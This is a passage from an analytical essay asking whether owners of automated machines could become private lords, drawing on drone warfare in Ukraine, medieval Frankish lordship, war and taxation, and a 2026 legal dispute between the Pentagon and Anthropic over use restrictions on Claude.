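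The original argument was weak on why an owner would prefer a lasting tie, but relational work might give him a reason. Imas describes such work as valuable partly for the worker's judgement, memory and attention. A nurse who has known an old man for ten years is worth more to him than a stranger, and no employment agency can replace her at short notice, so he would want to stop her from leaving. But his dependence on her also gives her bargaining power, which might win her good terms instead of a bond.

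Coercion would spoil some of these services. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that a therapist's attention is valuable because the therapist chooses to give it. A patient who knew that his therapist could not leave would have reason to doubt her sympathy. On this argument, the human work most likely to survive automation would be among the least suited to coercion. But other buyers want obedience. Imas cites Augustine on the lust for mastery and Rousseau on the need to feel superior, and someone with those desires might value a servant more if she could not refuse.

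McGurk and Khachaturov think that relational work could bring "a new idiom of subordination" even without force, in which workers would have to sell their personality and feelings as part of the job, as a flight attendant sells a smile. They also note that women, migrants and people on low incomes do most care work, so a higher price for human care might not raise the pay of the people who provide it. Relational work can be degrading, but it is still a market relationship if the worker can change employers.

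The most direct way to protect workers from dependence on one employer would be to give them more employers to choose from. Irwin and Brown report a proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because a tight job market gives workers several offers to choose from. Ten million such jobs at $50,000 a year would cost $500 billion, more than twice what the 10,000 owners would spend on their retainers at $20,000 per retainer. A servant who could take one of those jobs would have little reason to accept a lord's terms, even if the state and a few owners were the only employers hiring.

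## Who would control armed force

A servant who could fall back on a public job could refuse a lord's wages, but she might still need his guards. People in Gaul, Flanders and Japan sought lords partly out of fear, and safety would stay valuable even if human work were worth little. An owner of machines could sell protection only if he commanded his own armed force and the police and army did not already keep people safe. States hold nearly all heavy weapons today, but some writers expect automated weapons to change that.

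### From knights to gunmen to drones

Noah Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, argues that political power depends on who does the fighting. Quartz published the essay as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. In his account, mounted noblemen who had trained all their lives ruled the battlefield around 1400, until guns allowed a farmer with two weeks' training to shoot them off their horses. For centuries afterwards, rulers won wars by motivating large numbers of ordinary people, so they had to care what those people thought. Smith calls this "People Power". He admits that it also served Stalin and Mao, but thinks even they had to win popular support.

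The argument depends on the relative cost of soldiers and drones. Gunmen are so cheap to equip and train that poor guerrilla armies can wear down rich countries, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. If autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale, their owners would no longer need the general population as soldiers or have reason to fear it. Smith calls these owners "Robot Lords" and doubts that they would put up with taxes to support the poor.

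Smith's Robot Lords live in walled enclaves with robot servants and robot guards, while everyone else goes hungry outside, unable to farm or mine because robots guard the land as well. An outsider might get in through rare talent, or as "a novelty slave for a little while". The Robot Lords hold force but do not want labour or give protection, so Smith is describing exclusion more than medieval lordship. His claim about weapons still matters to the case for new lords, because an owner who could defend an enclave could defend clients too.

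### What Ukraine has added

Smith returned to the subject in November 2025 in *The future of war is the future of society*, a post on his blog, Noahpinion, where he called his forecast "utterly vindicated". He quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who describes a "kill zone" in Ukraine that reaches 20 to 25 kilometres from the forward troops, where drones cause most of the daily casualties.

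Smith went further in May 2026, in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*. He reports that drones now cause about 96 per cent of Russian casualties. His main source on cost, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, puts a small attack drone at $400 to $500, an artillery shell at about $4,000 and a tank at perhaps $5 million, so one tank costs about as much as 10,000 drones. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in drones, but a military exercise in Estonia in May 2025 supports his case for them. A team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day against a NATO force of several thousand.

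People are still on the battlefield, though. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, say that about 10,000 of the 2.4 million drones in Ukraine in one recent year, or 0.4 per cent, were AI-enabled. That share is probably rising quickly. Azhnyuk describes a drone that takes an order from a smartphone, finds its target, bombs it and flies home. But Smith concedes that Ukraine still cannot hold territory without soldiers, who hide in dugouts for months. DeLong adds that nobody knows how wars will go once both sides fight this way.

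Smith's 2014 essay is about rich individuals holding the weapons, whereas his 2025 and 2026 updates are about countries. He expects war to need more capital and less labour, and thinks China is best placed because it makes nearly all the necessary batteries and motors. He also cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that gunpowder wars built the modern state because the regimes that survived were those that learned to collect enough tax. If drone war works the same way, it will favour whoever can pay for the most drones.

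By a rough calculation, someone with $100 billion could defend a private estate against bandits, but would hold it only as long as the government let them. Smith says Ukraine uses about 60,000 small drones a day. At $500 each, they cost about $11 billion a year, or $11 million for each kilometre of a roughly 1,000-kilometre front. A square estate ten kilometres on each side has 40 kilometres of border, so defending it at Ukraine's rate would cost about $440 million a year. The owner could afford that, since a 5 per cent return on $100 billion is $5 billion a year. But the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, about 200 times that income.

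### Did a weapon create the first lords?

Smith's argument relies on the idea that a new weapon can determine who rules. The best-known application of that idea to the Middle Ages is the American historian Lynn White's 1962 argument that the stirrup produced feudalism, in the narrow sense of lords and vassals.

White revised a theory by the nineteenth-century German historian Heinrich Brunner, who thought that Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, took land from the church to support cavalry after fighting a Muslim army from Spain at Tours in 732. White accepted nearly all of this but thought the cause was the stirrup, which he believed reached the Franks in the early eighth century. It let a rider strike with a lance, using the full force of his horse, without falling off. Such horsemen were expensive, so rulers gave them land in return for service. As evidence, White pointed out that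 the Franks replaced their throwing axes with lances and longswords at about this time.

Historians soon attacked almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer accused him of "technical determinism", and wrote with Rodney Hilton that the stirrup made new methods of fighting possible but not inevitable. Armoured cavalry had fought without stirrups since the third century BC. Bernard Bachrach, quoted in *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark* (2010), found that cavalry was not "the decisive arm" of Martel's forces, and Donald Bullough reached a similar view. According to *Stirrup Thesis* (2022), a Medievalists.net article, White's idea became canon even though reviewers had refuted its details. White also wrote that the stirrup made the horseman of the past thousand years possible, which Jessica Hemming's textbook chapter *The Great Stirrup Controversy* calls "fundamentally"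 untrue.

The military historian Stephen Morillo reverses White's order of events, arguing that cavalry dominated because central authority had already failed. Good infantry has to drill together, which requires a government that can gather and pay the soldiers. Where government is weak, fighting falls to rural elites who own horses and raise their sons as warriors. Morillo finds the same pattern in medieval Japan and China. If he is right, drones would create private lords only where governments could no longer raise better forces of their own.

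Smith's story about guns has a similar weakness. Flemish townsmen on foot beat French knights at Courtrai in 1302, long before handguns mattered. Russian peasants became serfs just as the tsars were arming their infantry with muskets, so guns were compatible with serfdom. In 2025 Smith noted that firearms were common by the 1400s but armies grew huge only in the 1600s, once states had learned to tax and borrow on a larger scale. He now gives most of the credit to how societies organised themselves around the weapons, which is easier to defend than his 2014 claim that the gun may have liberated people.

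### How public force became private

The Frankish empire shows how lords can acquire armed force without any new weapon. Its kings governed through counts, officials who judged cases and raised troops in their districts. Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire in 843 after a civil war, while Vikings raided along its rivers. In the standard account, counts and then lesser men with castles gradually took over the king's rights to tax, judge and command, and by about 1000 were treating those rights as private property. Historians dispute the timing. Dominique Barthélemy argues that much of the change came around 900 and appeared in documents only later, while others put it in the twelfth century.

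In 864 Charles the Bald, who ruled the western part, ordered his subjects to pull down fortifications they had built without his permission, because their occupants were robbing the neighbours. He could not enforce the order for long. The *Annals of Saint-Bertin* record that in 859 some ordinary people living between the Seine and the Loire had sworn an oath together to defend themselves and fought the Vikings bravely. Frankish nobles killed them for forming the association without approval.

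A lord with a castle could demand payments from everyone in the district, including people who held no land from him. He offered them protection, but the danger often came from other lords or from him. From the late tenth century, bishops held assemblies at which knights swore not to rob peasants and clergy.

The first private lords were often men who held or had taken over a public official's powers and no longer answered to anyone above them. A modern equivalent would more likely be a general, a provincial governor or a police contractor than an inventor with a drone factory. The coal companies' police in Pennsylvania also got their powers from the state.

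### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Smith's claim that the need for soldiers gave ordinary people influence has better support in the twentieth century. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that wars fought with mass armies led to demands for higher taxes on the rich, which seemed fair when the state was conscripting poor men's labour. The top US federal income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, then fell to 25 per cent by 1925. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, they find little evidence in their later book that democratisation caused high taxes on the rich.

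Smith thinks the rich gave way because they feared armed crowds, whereas Scheve and Stasavage think voters accepted an argument about equal sacrifice. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, drones would remove a persuasive argument for redistribution as well as a threat to the rich. According to a summary by the campaign group Canadians for Tax Fairness, they conclude that the argument has already lost its force because recent wars have needed fewer soldiers.

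In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2021) qualify the finding with data from up to 18 countries since the late nineteenth century. They argue that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the resources to prevent it. Owners of automated capital would presumably have more resources than any earlier elite, so even a new war with mass armies might not raise their taxes.

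Rich countries have already given up mass armies. The United States ended conscription in 1973, when its top income tax rate was 70 per cent, and by 1988 the rate was 28 per cent. Yet Americans kept the vote, and their government now spends a larger share of national income on pensions and health care than it did then. The end of the mass army may have reduced redistribution to poorer people, but it did not drive them to seek private protectors. However, the professional army that replaced it is still made up of people who can refuse orders. An automated army would remove that check too, and the government would benefit from this before any private owner did.

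### Many small armies

Cheap weapons don't necessarily end up with the rich. Bateman and Feldstein describe drones spreading to many kinds of armed group. Weapons supplies are also hard to cut off. Russian weapons contain Western microchips, some of them ordinary refrigerator parts, that reach Russia through several other countries.

Sudan's civil war comes closest to large-scale private force. The Rapid Support Forces, which are fighting the army, grew out of militias that the government had armed in Darfur, and their commander's family made a fortune from gold. Feldstein reports that the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group, supplied it with advanced Chinese drones. These helped it take the city of El Fasher and strike Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from its territory. The army had earlier received drones from Egypt, Turkey and Iran. Both sides therefore depended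 on foreign states for their best weapons, and neither protected the people of El Fasher.

Yevgeny Prigozhin's career in Russia supports the same conclusion. He was a rich businessman who ran the Wagner mercenary company, and in June 2023 he sent its men towards Moscow. He called them back within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. President Putin said the state had fully funded Wagner.

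The best reason to expect many small powers is that drones currently favour defence. Feldstein compares Ukraine's drones to a wall that stops a larger army from massing its forces, and says two well-matched sides can now gain little ground. Castles had a similar effect around the year 1000, letting minor lords hold out against stronger ones. Feldstein is wary of predicting that the advantage will last, because autonomous weapons might return it to the attacker. While it lasts, an owner might find a district easier to hold than to conquer, but his neighbours or a town might benefit in the same way.

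### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In rich countries the more immediate issue is whether companies that make military AI can control how governments use it. A 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested this. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

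According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a firm out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

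The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down one designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels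 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Nobody in the case claimed that a company could command armed force, and for the question of private lords that matters more than who wins. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier should not reserve control over lawful military uses. The two sides disagree about whether a supplier may attach conditions, and about what the government may do to one that insists on them.

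Anthropic also had little practical control to give up. Its restrictions on the department were purely contractual, so it could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the department used the model. Other suppliers have had more control. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a naval drone attack. A supplier who runs the system can therefore stop a military operation, but this gives him much less power than directing one would.

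The government was strong partly because it had alternatives to Anthropic. Judge Lin noted that officials kept negotiating with the company just after blacklisting it, and were still discussing the use of its newer model, Mythos. If one company's AI had been far better than its rivals', Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors, and would have had to accept that company's terms or compel it by law. Competition between AI companies therefore helps keep armed force under government control. This is only partly reassuring for ordinary people, since a government with obedient machines could itself become a feudal lord, which the Gulf monarchies already resemble.

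### When private protection would be worth buying

An owner could become a lord by selling protection only if at least three conditions held in the same place at the same time.

Public order would have to be weak enough for people to want a private protector, but it could not collapse altogether. Where the police come when people call and the courts treat them fairly, a protector has little to offer beyond what a security firm sells now. If order collapsed, he would struggle to get the chips and batteries his machines need.

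The state would also have to allow private weapons, or be unable to stop them. American law has forbidden people to fly armed drones without federal permission since 2018, but the civil penalty is at most $25,000 a flight, which would hardly deter a billionaire. A government is more likely to grant a private group the power to use armed force than to lose that power in a fight. In 2025 Haiti, where gangs control most of the capital, hired a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to help fight them, partly with armed drones. Prince said the company would also help to tax goods crossing the border. A private firm that uses armed force and helps to collect taxes has some of the powers of a Frankish count, though it answers to the government that hired it.

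Finally, the owner would have to hold territory against competitors. Drones can make a district deadly to enter, but protecting its residents also means telling them apart from attackers, catching thieves and settling quarrels. Cheap drones would also let residents protect themselves. If 200 households put in $100 each, they could buy 40 drones at $500. These would not stop an army, but they might deter a gang, and they would limit what a lord could charge. He could demand much more if he stopped residents from arming, as the Frankish nobles did in 859.

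These conditions come closest to all being met in places such as Darfur and parts of Haiti, where states are poor and fighting is common. The owners of the most advanced machines are mostly in the United States and China, whose governments are among the least likely to let anyone else hold territory by force.
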